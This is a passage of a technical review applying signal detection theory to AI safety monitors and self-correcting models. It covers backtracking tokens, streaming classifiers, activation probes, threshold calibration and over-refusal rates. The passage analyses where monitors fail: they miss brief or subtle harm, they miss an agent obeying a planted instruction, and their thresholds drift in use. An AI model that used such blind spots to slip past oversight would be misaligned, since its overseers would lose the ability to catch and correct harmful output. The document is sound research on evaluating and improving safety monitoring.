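Unlike the training for the reset token, this reward directly penalises false alarms. A needless correction scores 1.5 points less than leaving harmless text alone, and a successful correction scores 2 points more than leaving a violation. The reward therefore encourages correction when the chance of a violation exceeds 1.5 / (1.5 + 2), or 43%. If half of the corrections turn out badly, this threshold rises to 52%.

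Training cut the share of successful attacks from 68–81% to 3–7%, depending on the model, when harmful text was inserted partway through an answer. On ordinary harmful requests, the share fell from 24–28% to 1–2%. When the researchers stopped one trained model from writing the backtracking tokens, its attack success rate on ordinary harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, so most of the improvement came from corrections.

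Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed, which Sel, Keshava and colleagues take as a sign that the model backtracks mainly when there is a violation. But they don't report a false alarm rate on harmless text. They also don't compare answer quality after the reinforcement learning; the 49.4% applies to the earlier stage.

The penalty for false alarms also depends on the critic's accuracy. The critic's three candidate prompts reached about 98% accuracy on 100 examples, but 43 of these were severe violations, 38 medium and 19 mild. Apparently none were harmless, so the figure measures only how often the critic detects violations. If the critic often mistakes harmless text for harmful, the training rewards the model for removing that text.

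The critic's instructions set a low threshold for harm. In one of their examples, an answer about a registered nurse says "She often collaborates", which the critic marks as a violation and changes to "They often collaborate". Some readers would welcome the edit and others would find it needless. A tester has to decide whether such cases count as harm before counting hits and false alarms, because a broad definition can relabel many false alarms as hits.

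### Recovering while reasoning

Models trained to reason write a long series of steps before their final answer, and they can correct themselves in those steps. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three such models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. A separate guard model reads the reasoning and finds the point where it becomes unsafe. The training software saves the reasoning up to that point, has the model continue from there and rewards the model if the final answer is safe.

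For harmless requests, the model earns the reward only if its answer is both safe and helpful. It therefore learns to resume and help even when the guard wrongly flags its reasoning, but the reward doesn't penalise the needless detour.

The table shows how often the models resisted disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset and how often they answered the safe requests in XSTest.

| Model | Harmful requests resisted, before | After | XSTest requests answered, before | After |
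|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8% | 94.6% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 95.1% | 98.8% | 96.4% |

The two DeepSeek models improved on both measures, which a lower threshold alone could not achieve. Qwen3-8B refused about nine of XSTest's 250 harmless requests instead of three. By comparison, training the same models to imitate safe reasoning from the STAR-1 dataset lowered the share of XSTest requests they answered by 11 to 18 percentage points.

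The reward for helping probably explains part of this success. After reinforcement learning with the same reward but no recovery training, Qwen3-8B answered 98.5% of XSTest requests but resisted only 82.8% of the disguised harmful requests. Recovery training raised resistance by 12 points and lowered helpfulness by two.

These results count final answers to requests. A model that repeatedly flagged harmless reasoning as possibly unsafe before giving a good answer would still get full marks on XSTest. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used only unsafe reasoning when they started models mid-reasoning, so those tests measure hit rates but not false alarm rates. The models also remained weak against subtle harm. When attacks made unsafe reasoning look innocent, the two DeepSeek models gave safe answers in only 23.5% and 37% of cases, up from zero before training.

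### Hits and false alarms at two settings

The reset and red flag studies don't report both hit and false-alarm rates at two bias settings, so readers can't check their d'. Two other sets of results nearly meet this requirement, but neither measures a model correcting its own text.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested their guard model on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, treating GPT-4o's judgements as correct. The guard flags a passage when a set number of tokens in a row look unsafe, so requiring more tokens raises the threshold. The rates below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and error counts in the study.

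*SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether an AI agent stops before an action that should wait. A hit is a necessary stop, and a false alarm is a needless one. The agent in the table is gemini-3.5-flash, run with two different amounts of reasoning.

| Monitor and setting | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, five tokens in a row | 62% | 24% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Guard, two tokens in a row | 65% | 30% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
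| Agent, minimal reasoning | 96% | 16% | 2.7 | −0.4 |
| Agent, high reasoning | 98% | 34% | 2.5 | −0.8 |

In both cases, hits and false alarms rose together while d' hardly changed. With more reasoning, the agent stopped in one more of the 50 cases where stopping was necessary and in ten more of the 56 where it wasn't. Increasing reasoning effort seems mostly to have shifted the agent's bias toward stopping.

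The guard, set to two tokens, flagged three in ten of the safe passages, although Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude from its precision of 94.2% that it rarely raises false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are unsafe. About 88% of the passages in this test were unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have had a precision of about 88%.

### Resuming after a false alarm

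If a model stops at harmless text by mistake but can resume, it can write the text again and still help the user, which is an advantage over a model that refuses. Developers could then accept more false alarms to catch more harmful text.

To estimate roughly how much this could save, suppose a model writes 1,000 harmless answers of 500 tokens each and raises a false alarm in 5% of them.

| Response to a false alarm | Answers lost | Text wasted |
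|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 50 | The part already written |
| Start again, on average halfway through | 0 | 12,500 tokens, or 2.5% of all text |
| Remove and rewrite a 20-token passage | 0 | 1,000 tokens, or 0.2% of all text |

The figures hold only if the model always resumes with an equally good answer. If it refused after half of its needless restarts, the user would still lose 25 answers.

Whether a model resumes well probably depends on its training. The reset token's safety examples paired resets with safe answers to unsafe prompts, and many such answers are refusals, so a model may have learned that a refusal follows a reset. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) adds to this concern by finding that the refusal statements in safety training data, separately from the reasons given for them, contribute significantly to false refusals. BSAFE+ is more promising because the model learns to continue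 its original answer, and Self-ReSET rewards models for returning to a helpful answer.

Evidence from other kinds of correction is less encouraging. After McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned a model, it restarted more often but no more successfully. But that model was off topic when it restarted, and resuming an answer that was already good may be easier.

Checking also has drawbacks that resuming doesn't remove. *Think Twice, Generate Once* describes a method that needs no training. Every 32 tokens, software prompts the model to judge whether its text is harmful and, if the model judges that it is, returns to the last point that passed. With checks throughout the answer, the share of unsafe answers to one set of harmful requests fell from 77.5% to 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the quality of its summaries of harmless conversations did not fall. But more checks slowed the summaries,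 and false alarms can add up over many checks.

To reduce the delay, the researchers trained a small network to predict how many checks each request needs. With this network, Llama summarised the test conversations in about 4,000 seconds, compared with 4,822 with one fixed check per answer, and resisted more attacks. The researchers acknowledge that the method can mistake harmless text for harmful and make the writing less fluent, but their main results don't include a false alarm rate.

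Deleting text also causes a problem when users see an answer as the model writes it. With a reset token, the service must either hold the answer back or let it vanish from the screen. Removing short passages requires only a small delay, since the software can hold back the last few dozen tokens. An ordinary chat model can't delete what it has written, so every false alarm stays in the answer.

The ability to resume therefore makes each false alarm less damaging, but it doesn't improve the model's evidence of harm, and the trade-off between hits and false alarms remains. None of the backtracking studies measures what happens after a false alarm on harmless text, so we don't know how much less damaging it is. A tester could find out by taking a model trained to reset or backtrack, inserting the special tokens at random points in good answers to harmless requests, letting the model continue,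 and asking judges to compare the results with the uninterrupted answers. The share of refusals, the drop in quality and the extra length would together show how much damage one false alarm does.

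## Choosing a threshold when harm is rare and text is checked repeatedly

A well-trained model writes far more harmless answers than harmful ones, so even a monitor with a low false alarm rate can interrupt more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 80% of harmful answers and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. In 100,000 answers, it has 80 hits and 4,995 false alarms, so only 1.6% of its alarms are correct. With the same hit rate and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and 44% of its alarms would be correct.

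If π is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are right = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, 94% of the alarms from the monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would be correct. Such a test doesn't show how many of its alarms would be false when harm is rare.

With its threshold raised enough to cut its false alarm rate to 0.1%, that monitor would catch only 27% of harmful answers, and 21% of its alarms would be correct. Catching 80% of harmful answers at that false alarm rate requires a d' of 3.9, and the monitor's d' is 2.49.

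### Finding the cheapest threshold

A monitor can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false, because a false alarm may waste a few seconds while a miss may lead to an overdose. The best threshold depends on the base rate of harm and on how bad each kind of error is.

Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a given amount of evidence is in harmful text than in harmless text. The odds that a passage with this evidence is harmful are L × π / (1 − π). If the monitor carries on, it risks the cost of a miss, and if it acts, it risks the cost of a false alarm. Acting is cheaper on average when:

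L > ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If β is the right-hand side and the two evidence curves are normal and equally wide, the best criterion is:

c = ln(β) / d'

Suppose again that 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, and that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Then β is about 10. For a d' of 2.49, the best c is 0.92, which gives 63% hits and 1.5% false alarms. Only 4% of the alarms are correct, but each hit prevents a miss, which is as bad as 100 false alarms. For a d' of 1.0, the value used earlier for subtle harm, the best c is 2.3, and the monitor catches under 4% of the harm.

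The best threshold for a weak detector can therefore be one that misses most subtle harm. In this example, never correcting anything is as bad as 100 false alarms per 1,000 answers, and using the weak detector at its best threshold is as bad as 99. Lowering the threshold until the detector caught 80% of the harm would interrupt 44% of harmless answers and be as bad as about 457 false alarms.

The conclusion depends heavily on the costs, as the table shows for the same base rate.

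| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best hit and false alarm rates, d' 2.49 | Best hit and false alarm rates, d' 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% and 0.1% | Almost 0% for both |
| 100 | 63% and 1.5% | 4% and 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 89% and 11% | 69% and 31% |
| 10,000 | 98.5% and 37% | 99.7% and 96% |

The weak detector interrupts almost nothing when a miss is treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and almost everything when a miss is treated as 10,000 times as bad. A developer who defends a low hit rate on subtle harm therefore also has to defend the ratio they chose. For wrong doses, a ratio of 100 may well be too low.

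Reducing the loss from a false alarm has the same effect as increasing the loss from a miss. If resuming after a needless correction loses only a tenth as much as refusing, the best policy moves down one row, whereas it moves up one row if harm is ten times rarer. The baggage searchers who missed more targets when targets were rare had moved their thresholds in the direction this formula implies.

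The formula also assumes that a correction removes the harm. If only half of corrections work, acting prevents half as much harm, so β doubles. With a d' of 2.49 and a cost ratio of 100, the hit rate at the best threshold then falls from 63% to 52%.

A model with a single threshold can't apply a separate policy to each kind of harm. For example, assume that blatant harm (d' 2.49) and subtle harm (d' 1.0) are equally common and together affect 1 answer in 1,000. If missing a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best shared threshold catches 57% of the blatant harm and 10% of the subtle harm, with false alarms on 1.1% of harmless answers.

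Developers often set a limit on false alarms instead of estimating how bad each kind of error is. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) describes both approaches: a developer can maximise the hit rate within a false alarm limit, or can assign a benefit to hits and a penalty to false alarms and maximise the total benefit minus the total penalty and the cost of running the monitor. But a limit also implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At the same base rate, a 1% limit is the best choice for a d' of 2.49 if a miss is 68 times as bad as a false alarm, and for a d' of 1.0 if it is 161 times as bad. Applying one limit to every subject therefore treats misses as worse where detection is weak, perhaps unintentionally.

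### Many checks of one answer

So far, each answer has had one check. A monitor that runs while a model writes may check the text every few tokens, and one false alarm at any check is enough to interrupt a good answer. If each of n independent checks has a false alarm rate of p, the rate for the whole answer is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 0.1% false alarm rate, forty independent checks will wrongly flag 3.9% of harmless answers. Gao calculates that with a 5% rate per check, this share reaches 40.1% after ten checks and 64.2% after twenty.

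The same arithmetic applies to a chat model that corrects itself, because it could write "Wait" at any token. McKenzie and colleagues found no restarts in 7,892 undisturbed answers, so the true rate is probably below 0.04% per answer. If those answers averaged 500 tokens, that is less than one restart per million harmless tokens. A threshold that looks extreme for a single token may be reasonable for a whole answer, since every token is another chance for a false alarm.

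Checks of the same answer are rarely independent. A correct answer about opioid doses may look alarming at every check, while one about hot-water bottles never does. If each of n checks has a false-alarm rate of p and the checks aren't independent, the false-alarm rate for the whole answer can be anywhere from p, if the same answers set off every check, to n × p, if no answer sets off more than one. For forty checks at 0.1%, the range is 0.1% to 4%.

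In real data, false alarms seem to cluster in the same sessions. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe on sessions in which an AI agent did computer tasks for a user. They divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action. At one setting, the probe flagged 0.80% of chunks in harmless sessions and 5.44% of those sessions. Their counts imply about 13 chunks per harmless session, and 13 independent checks at 0.80% would have flagged about 10% of sessions. Differences in session length may explain part of the gap, but clustering probably contributed too.

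The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold at each check, but the monitor then misses more harmful passages. To keep false alarms at 0.1% of answers over forty independent checks, the rate per check must fall to 0.0025%, which requires raising the threshold by almost one standard deviation. A monitor with a d' of 3.9 would then catch 45% of harmful passages at any one check, down from 80%. If the harm were visible at five independent checks, the monitor would still catch 95%. Repeated checks therefore help more with long harmful passages than with a single wrong number.

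### Smoothing the score

A remedy with fewer drawbacks is to average the evidence over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd reading can't stop an answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, do this in a system that monitors Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They average their probe's score over 16 tokens during training. In use, they switch to a running average weighted towards recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number. They reason that real harm should produce consistent evidence, while false alarms often come from isolated spikes.

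How much smoothing helps depends on how long the evidence lasts. If the noise at each token is independent, averaging over 16 tokens reduces it to a quarter. Evidence that lasts for all 16 tokens keeps its full strength, so d' becomes four times as large. Evidence that lasts for four tokens shrinks as much as the noise, so d' stays the same. For evidence at a single token, d' falls to a quarter. The noise in neighbouring tokens is usually correlated, so the real gains are smaller.

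Smoothing could therefore hide the error in the paracetamol answer if the evidence of harm appears only at the word "eight". If the following tokens also show it, smoothing could make the error easier to detect. A tester can check which is the case by plotting the probe's score for each token.

Averaging over a whole conversation would dilute a short harmful passage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) introduces a probe for users' prompts to Gemini that takes weighted averages over short windows and keeps the highest one. The paper reports that its findings informed the probes Google deployed to limit misuse.

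### Requiring more than one sign of harm

A monitor can also wait until several checks have found harm before stopping an answer. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built the Streaming Content Monitor, a separate model that reads an answer as it appears and stops it after flagging a set number of tokens as harmful. Raising that number reduces false alarms but increases misses.

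In this invented example, each answer gets forty independent checks. Each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm on harmless text and a 50% chance of detecting harmful text. The hit rates don't include false alarms on the harmless parts of harmful answers.

| Detections needed to stop the answer | False alarms | Hits if harm is visible at five checks | Hits if harm is visible at one check |
|---|---|---|---|
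| 1 | 33% | 97% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 81% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 50% | 0% |

Requiring two detections removes most false alarms and only modestly reduces hits on long harmful passages, but it makes brief harm undetectable. It also helps less if false alarms cluster, because an answer that triggers one will probably trigger another.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, build a similar requirement into a probe's training. They wanted to stop probes from raising an alarm whenever a harmless conversation mentions a sensitive biological or chemical term. Starting from the method of Cunningham and colleagues, they score each training conversation by the average of its eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so a harmful conversation needs several high-scoring windows to get a high score. A further penalty discourages isolated spikes in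 harmless conversations. In use, the probe relies on a running average instead of counting windows.

On biological conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the new training raised the hit rate at 1% false alarms by 35.55% relative to the earlier method. The evidence may be less spread out than the name "segment-level coherence" implies, because the windows overlap and eight adjacent ones cover only 23 tokens. He and colleagues also found that long, harmless technical conversations still cause false alarms, because they produce the sustained evidence the probe detects.

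A monitor can instead combine the evidence from every check. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) calculates the likelihood ratio for all the scores so far. If the monitor acts only when this ratio exceeds 1/α, the chance that it ever acts on a harmless answer is at most α, however many checks it makes. Limiting that chance to 0.1% requires a threshold of 1,000.

That guarantee holds only if the likelihood ratios are correct, and in practice they must be estimated. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on Mistral-7B's solutions to mathematics problems. When the false alarm limit was set at 5% or 10%, the method exceeded it. A second version, which sets the threshold using additional harmless examples, stayed within the limits.

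### Calibrating on whole answers

The most direct way to account for repeated checks is to count each harmless answer once. The tester runs the monitor on a set of harmless answers, making every check it would make in use, and records the highest score for each answer. The tester then sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of these maximum scores exceeds it. There is no need to estimate the correlation between checks, because the maximum scores already reflect it.

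Schirmer and colleagues use this approach in their calibrated monitor, called CRC after conformal risk control, the statistical method behind it. A separate model, the verifier, scores the text at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. Suppose k of n harmless calibration answers cause a false alarm at some step. To keep false alarms below a limit ε, the method picks the most sensitive threshold for which:

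(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

If the calibration set has 1,000 harmless answers and the limit on false alarms is 1%, the threshold may cause at most nine false alarms in that set. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the possibility that the next answer is worse than those already seen.

This keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average, over all the calibration sets a tester might have drawn, but one unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. Gao uses a stricter rule that keeps the rate within the limit with 95% confidence. It would allow only four false alarms in the same 1,000 answers. Even if the threshold lets through no false alarms during calibration, this rule needs a minimum number of harmless answers:

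| False alarm limit | Harmless answers needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These answers must be independent. One of Gao's tests, on agents using websites, had only 23 independent harmless cases. That was too few to certify even a 10% limit, so the rule set no threshold.

#### Good calibration and weak evidence

Calibration controls false alarms but can't make the evidence of harm any stronger. Schirmer and colleagues tested CRC on two collections of harmful and harmless output, and false alarms stayed within the limit on both. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the hit rates for a false-alarm limit of 20%. CRC caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs on FineHarm, a dataset of single answers that Li and colleagues built for their own monitor. On the Anthropic Red Teaming conversations, it caught 32%, while the likelihood-ratio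 method caught 54%.

The verifiers probably explain most of the difference between the two datasets. The FineHarm verifier had been trained on that same dataset to recognise harm token by token. The verifier for the Anthropic conversations was Llama Guard, which had no such training. If the false alarm rate was close to 20% in both tests, d' was about 3.4 with the specialised verifier and 0.4 with Llama Guard.

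On the Anthropic conversations, CRC raised its correct alarms earlier, after 26% of the conversation on average, compared with 55% for the likelihood-ratio method. By halfway through, the user may already have read the worst part.

In a test on mathematical errors, Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier with a signal the writing model already produces, the lowest probability it gave to any token in a step. With false alarms limited to 30%, monitors caught about half of the incorrect solutions using this signal and more than 90% using the verifier. This is some evidence against the idea that a model could catch its errors mainly by noticing its own improbable words.

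#### Monitors trained on complete answers

A monitor that works well on complete answers can raise more false alarms on unfinished ones. Li and colleagues tested ModernBERT, a small text classifier trained on complete answers. When it judged answers as they appeared, its false alarm rate rose from 3.1% to 9.3%, while its hit rate hardly changed (96.0% and 96.5%). The extra checks and the difficulty of judging half a sentence may each explain part of the rise.

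Guan and colleagues found a larger drop with a language model fine-tuned to classify complete answers. It had an AUC of 0.995 on complete answers, but during generation it caught only 57.5% of harmful answers and raised a false alarm on 16.3% of safe ones, even though its threshold was based on the highest score in each safe calibration answer.

#### Thresholds that shift in use

Calibration works only if the answers used for it resemble those the monitor will check. When Guan and colleagues set thresholds for 1% false alarms on complete answers, their four probes produced 2.5–6.8% on the test set. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 18.7–20.0%. The rate can also be lower than intended. Cunningham and colleagues set one classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use, and it refused 0.038% of their production traffic.

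A probe's false alarm rate can vary widely between sets of sessions, even at one threshold. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag 5% of harmless sessions in a mixed validation set. At that threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, 6.93% of harmless sessions from deployment and 19.3% of harmless sessions from one outside supplier, though the last figure is very uncertain.

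The false alarm rate also depends on answer length, because longer answers are checked more times. If a threshold gives false alarms on 0.1% of harmless answers that are each checked forty times, the rate could be almost 1% for answers ten times as long. A tester should calibrate the threshold on answers of realistic length, or report the false alarm rate separately for short and long ones.

### Detectors at work during generation

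The detectors below judged text as a model wrote it, or replayed it in the same order. The last column shows what share of alarms would be right if 1 case in 1,000 were harmful.

| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse probe, strict setting | 80.2% | 0.98% | 3.2 | 7.6% |
| Cyber misuse probe, lenient setting | 94.1% | 5.44% | 3.2 | 1.7% |
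| Guan and colleagues' moving-average probe | 91.3% | 1.7% | 3.5 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, a text classifier built for unfinished answers | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3.2 | 1.6% |
| ModernBERT on unfinished answers | 96.5% | 9.3% | 3.1 | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuned text classifier on unfinished answers | 57.5% | 16.3% | 1.2 | 0.4% |

The test sets differ, so small differences between rows mean little. Much of the harmful text came from openly harmful requests, which makes it easier to detect than a wrong dose in an otherwise helpful answer. Even so, at this base rate, fewer than one in ten alarms from any of these detectors would be correct.

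#### The cyber misuse probe

Alfano and colleagues' detector, the Iris Cyber Probe, reads the activations of Beam, a large language model, at every token. It keeps a running memory of the session instead of scoring each token separately, so a command that looks innocent alone can raise the score if the earlier requests were suspicious. The researchers calibrated the thresholds on whole sessions, and the test set contained 2,828 harmful and 3,454 harmless sessions.

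The two settings give almost the same d', so moving from the strict to the lenient setting seems to change only the threshold. The slope between the two points, calculated as in the earlier unequal-width example, is 0.98, which suggests the two evidence curves are about equally wide. Two points are too few to show that this holds at much lower false alarm rates.

The lenient setting catches another 13.9% of harmful sessions and interrupts another 4.5% of harmless ones. If 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, it is the better choice only when missing a harmful session is worse than interrupting about 320 harmless ones.

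A session counts as a hit if the probe flags any part of it, including the user's request. At the strict setting, the probe caught 71.4% of harmful requests but 62.3% of harmful chunks in the model's own assistance. The gap was smaller at the lenient setting, where it caught 94.7% and 92.4%. So a session-level hit rate may overstate how well a monitor detects harm in what the model writes.

The probe can also flag a harmful session late. At the lenient setting, the first flag fell before or within the first harmful chunk in 66% of harmful sessions. In 28% it came later, and in 6% there was no flag. The labels came from a language model acting as judge, so all these rates measure agreement with that judge. The researchers read chunks from harmful sessions that the probe had flagged but the judge had labelled harmless, and many appeared to be harmful.

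#### Two thresholds in sequence

Cunningham and colleagues limit the damage from false alarms by using two detectors. A linear probe scores every exchange using Claude's activations. If that score passes a low threshold, a classifier that uses more compute also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. Only a high combined score leads to a refusal.

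The two thresholds follow from the cost formula. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm only adds some computation, but the combined system's has to be high because a false alarm there denies a user an answer. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. More than 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged therefore passed the second check.

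Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes, because one can correct the other.

The 0.05% of exchanges that were flagged includes any that were really harmful, so the false alarm rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. This figure also limits the base rate. If the system caught 80% of the harm it looks for, at most 1 exchange in 1,600 contained such harm.

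The study doesn't give a matching hit rate. When the probe was used alone and set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, it failed to flag a harmful answer in about 1.4% of some 7,000 test exchanges. That total includes exchanges in which the model gave no harmful answer, so the 1.4% isn't a miss rate.

### Why a high AUC can mislead

The AUC averages performance over all thresholds, including many that would interrupt a third or half of all harmless answers. When harm is rare, only thresholds with very few false alarms are practical, and the AUC is a poor guide to performance at those thresholds.

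In Llorente-Saguer's tests on users' requests, ShieldGemma, the safety classifier mentioned earlier, had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful requests at a false alarm rate of 1%. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

An AUC of 0.94 is compatible with very different hit rates at that threshold. With two normal curves, the result depends on their widths:

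| Width of the harmful curve relative to the harmless one | AUC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.94 | 30% |
| 1.0 | 0.94 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 62% |

Gao reports a more extreme case, in which a probe predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction planted in the material it was reading. The probe's AUC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction. The AUC was calculated on individual attempts, while the threshold applied to the highest score in a group of ten attempts at the same task. A few high-scoring harmless attempts pushed the threshold above the scores of all the harmful ones. With only 38 cases, the true hit rate could be as high as about 8%.

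Choosing a detector by its AUC can also lead to the wrong choice. In tests by Guan and colleagues, a probe that averaged over all tokens had a higher AUC on complete answers than a moving-average probe (0.982 against 0.971). During generation, both caught about 91% of harmful answers, but the all-token probe raised false alarms on 8.1% of safe answers, compared with 1.7% for the moving-average probe.

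A small gain in AUC can likewise accompany a large gain in hit rate at strict thresholds. The training method of He and colleagues raised the AUC from 97.40% to 98.21%. If the two score distributions were normal and equally wide, that would raise the hit rate at 1% false alarms from about 66% to 74%, a relative gain of 12%. The reported relative gain in hit rate was about three times as large, so most of the improvement must have been at the strict thresholds that matter in use.

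He and colleagues therefore also report an AUC calculated on a logarithmic scale, for false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. The logarithmic scale gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. This AUC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold. For a particular use, the hit rate at the intended false alarm rate is more informative, if the test has enough harmless answers to measure that false alarm rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 harmless answers would produce only one false alarm on average, and more than a third of such tests would produce none.

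## Testing whether a change improved detection or only moved the threshold

Suppose a developer rewrites a model's instructions, and the share of harmful passages the model corrects rises from 60% to 80%. The share of harmless passages it corrects also rises, from 2% to 7%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 7% |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of each | 79% | 86.5% |
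| d' | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| c | 0.90 | 0.32 |

The model now corrects its text more readily but is no better at telling harmful text from harmless text. Anyone who looked only at the hit rate or only at accuracy would have wrongly concluded that detection had improved.

The new instructions may still be worth having. If 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, they help only if a miss is more than about 250 times as bad as a false alarm, whereas better evidence would help at any ratio.

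### Running the comparison

A before-and-after test takes five steps:

1. Fix the matched passages, the sampling settings and the judge before making the change.
2. Run the old and new versions on every passage, and count the corrections of harmful and harmless text.
3. Calculate d' and c for each version, then the change in each.
4. Resample the pairs of passages as for a single d', keeping both versions' results for a pair together, and recalculate the changes. After 2,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the values give a confidence interval.
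5. Repeat the comparison at other thresholds if possible.

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are sometimes enough to answer the question. If one rose and the other fell by more than chance would explain, something other than the threshold must have changed.

The prompt format also has to stay the same. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with the versions their developers had later trained as assistants. Assistants normally receive text in a chat format that base models don't use, so Laubrock gave both versions an identical plain prompt and treated comparisons across formats as unreliable.

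Intervals matter most when someone claims that sensitivity did not change. With 200 passages of each kind and separate samples for the two versions, the margin of error in the worked example would be about ±0.27 for the change in c and ±0.55 for the change in d'. The fall in c is clear, but d' could have moved by half a standard deviation in either direction. Narrowing the margin for d' to ±0.3 would take about 670 passages of each kind. Using the same passages for both versions should reduce both the margins and the number of passages needed, because much of the variation between passages cancels out.

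The margin of error for d' is twice as wide as the one for c because only the formula for c divides by two. A study can therefore easily find a significant change in c but not in d', even if both changed by the same amount.

### Why one threshold may not be enough

The worked example also assumes that the curves for harmful and harmless text are equally wide. If the harmful curve is wider, lowering the threshold alone should have raised the hit rate by less than it actually rose, so part of the rise must come from better evidence.

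A measure called d_a allows for unequal widths:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

Here s is the standard deviation of the harmless curve divided by that of the harmful one. When s is 1, d_a equals d'.

| Width of the harmful curve relative to the harmless one | Hit rate expected from the threshold alone | d_a before | d_a after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| 1.25 | 76% | 2.09 | 2.23 |
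| 2.0 | 71% | 1.62 | 2.00 |

It is just as easy to mistake a shifted threshold for a change in sensitivity. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated thousands of memory experiments in which two conditions had the same sensitivity but different thresholds. A sound measure should show a significant difference in only about 5% of such experiments. The common measures, including d', often exceeded that rate, while d_a generally did not. In earlier simulations they describe, the rate of false findings rose with the size of the experiment, sometimes to 100%, so repeating such a study with more data would tend to confirm the wrong conclusion.

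The area under the ROC curve avoids the assumption of equal widths, but Levi and colleagues found that the usual way of calculating it, joining a few measured points with straight lines, leaves out some of the area. The amount left out depends on where the points lie, so a model with a high threshold can seem less sensitive than it is.

Estimating s requires several operating points from each version. A tester who samples twenty continuations of every passage already has the data for this. The tester can set a lenient threshold by counting a passage as corrected if at least one continuation corrects it, and stricter ones by requiring five or ten. If the model has a restart token with an adjustable bias, the tester can vary that bias instead.

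Laubrock obtained a graded score from a single prompt by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answer words. To score self-correction, a tester could add up the probabilities of typical openings of a correction, such as "Wait", immediately after the supplied text, though this would miss corrections that come later.

### System prompts

Instructions are the easiest thing to change, and they can change behavior a lot. In the off-topic tests, a one-sentence instruction raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%, but there was no false alarm rate to compare with this increase.

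Gupta and Tanwisuth measured both rates, but for refusals of users' requests rather than corrections of a model's own text. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, which told the model, for example, to answer directly, to refuse unsafe requests or to ask about unclear ones. They wrote each kind at three levels of detail, with three wordings per level, for a total of 72 prompts.

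The effect sizes are given as partial eta squared, which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor in the analysis explains. The kind of prompt had an effect of 0.286 on the criterion and 0.080 on sensitivity. The level of detail also affected the criterion (0.188) but had no significant effect on sensitivity (0.014).

These figures make the gap between the two effects look larger than it is in standard deviations. The average criterion differed by 0.25 between prompts that stressed answering and prompts that stressed refusing. Average d' differed by 0.21 between prompts that stressed answering and prompts that stressed evidence. Estimates of d' are noisier, which adds unexplained variation and lowers its partial eta squared.

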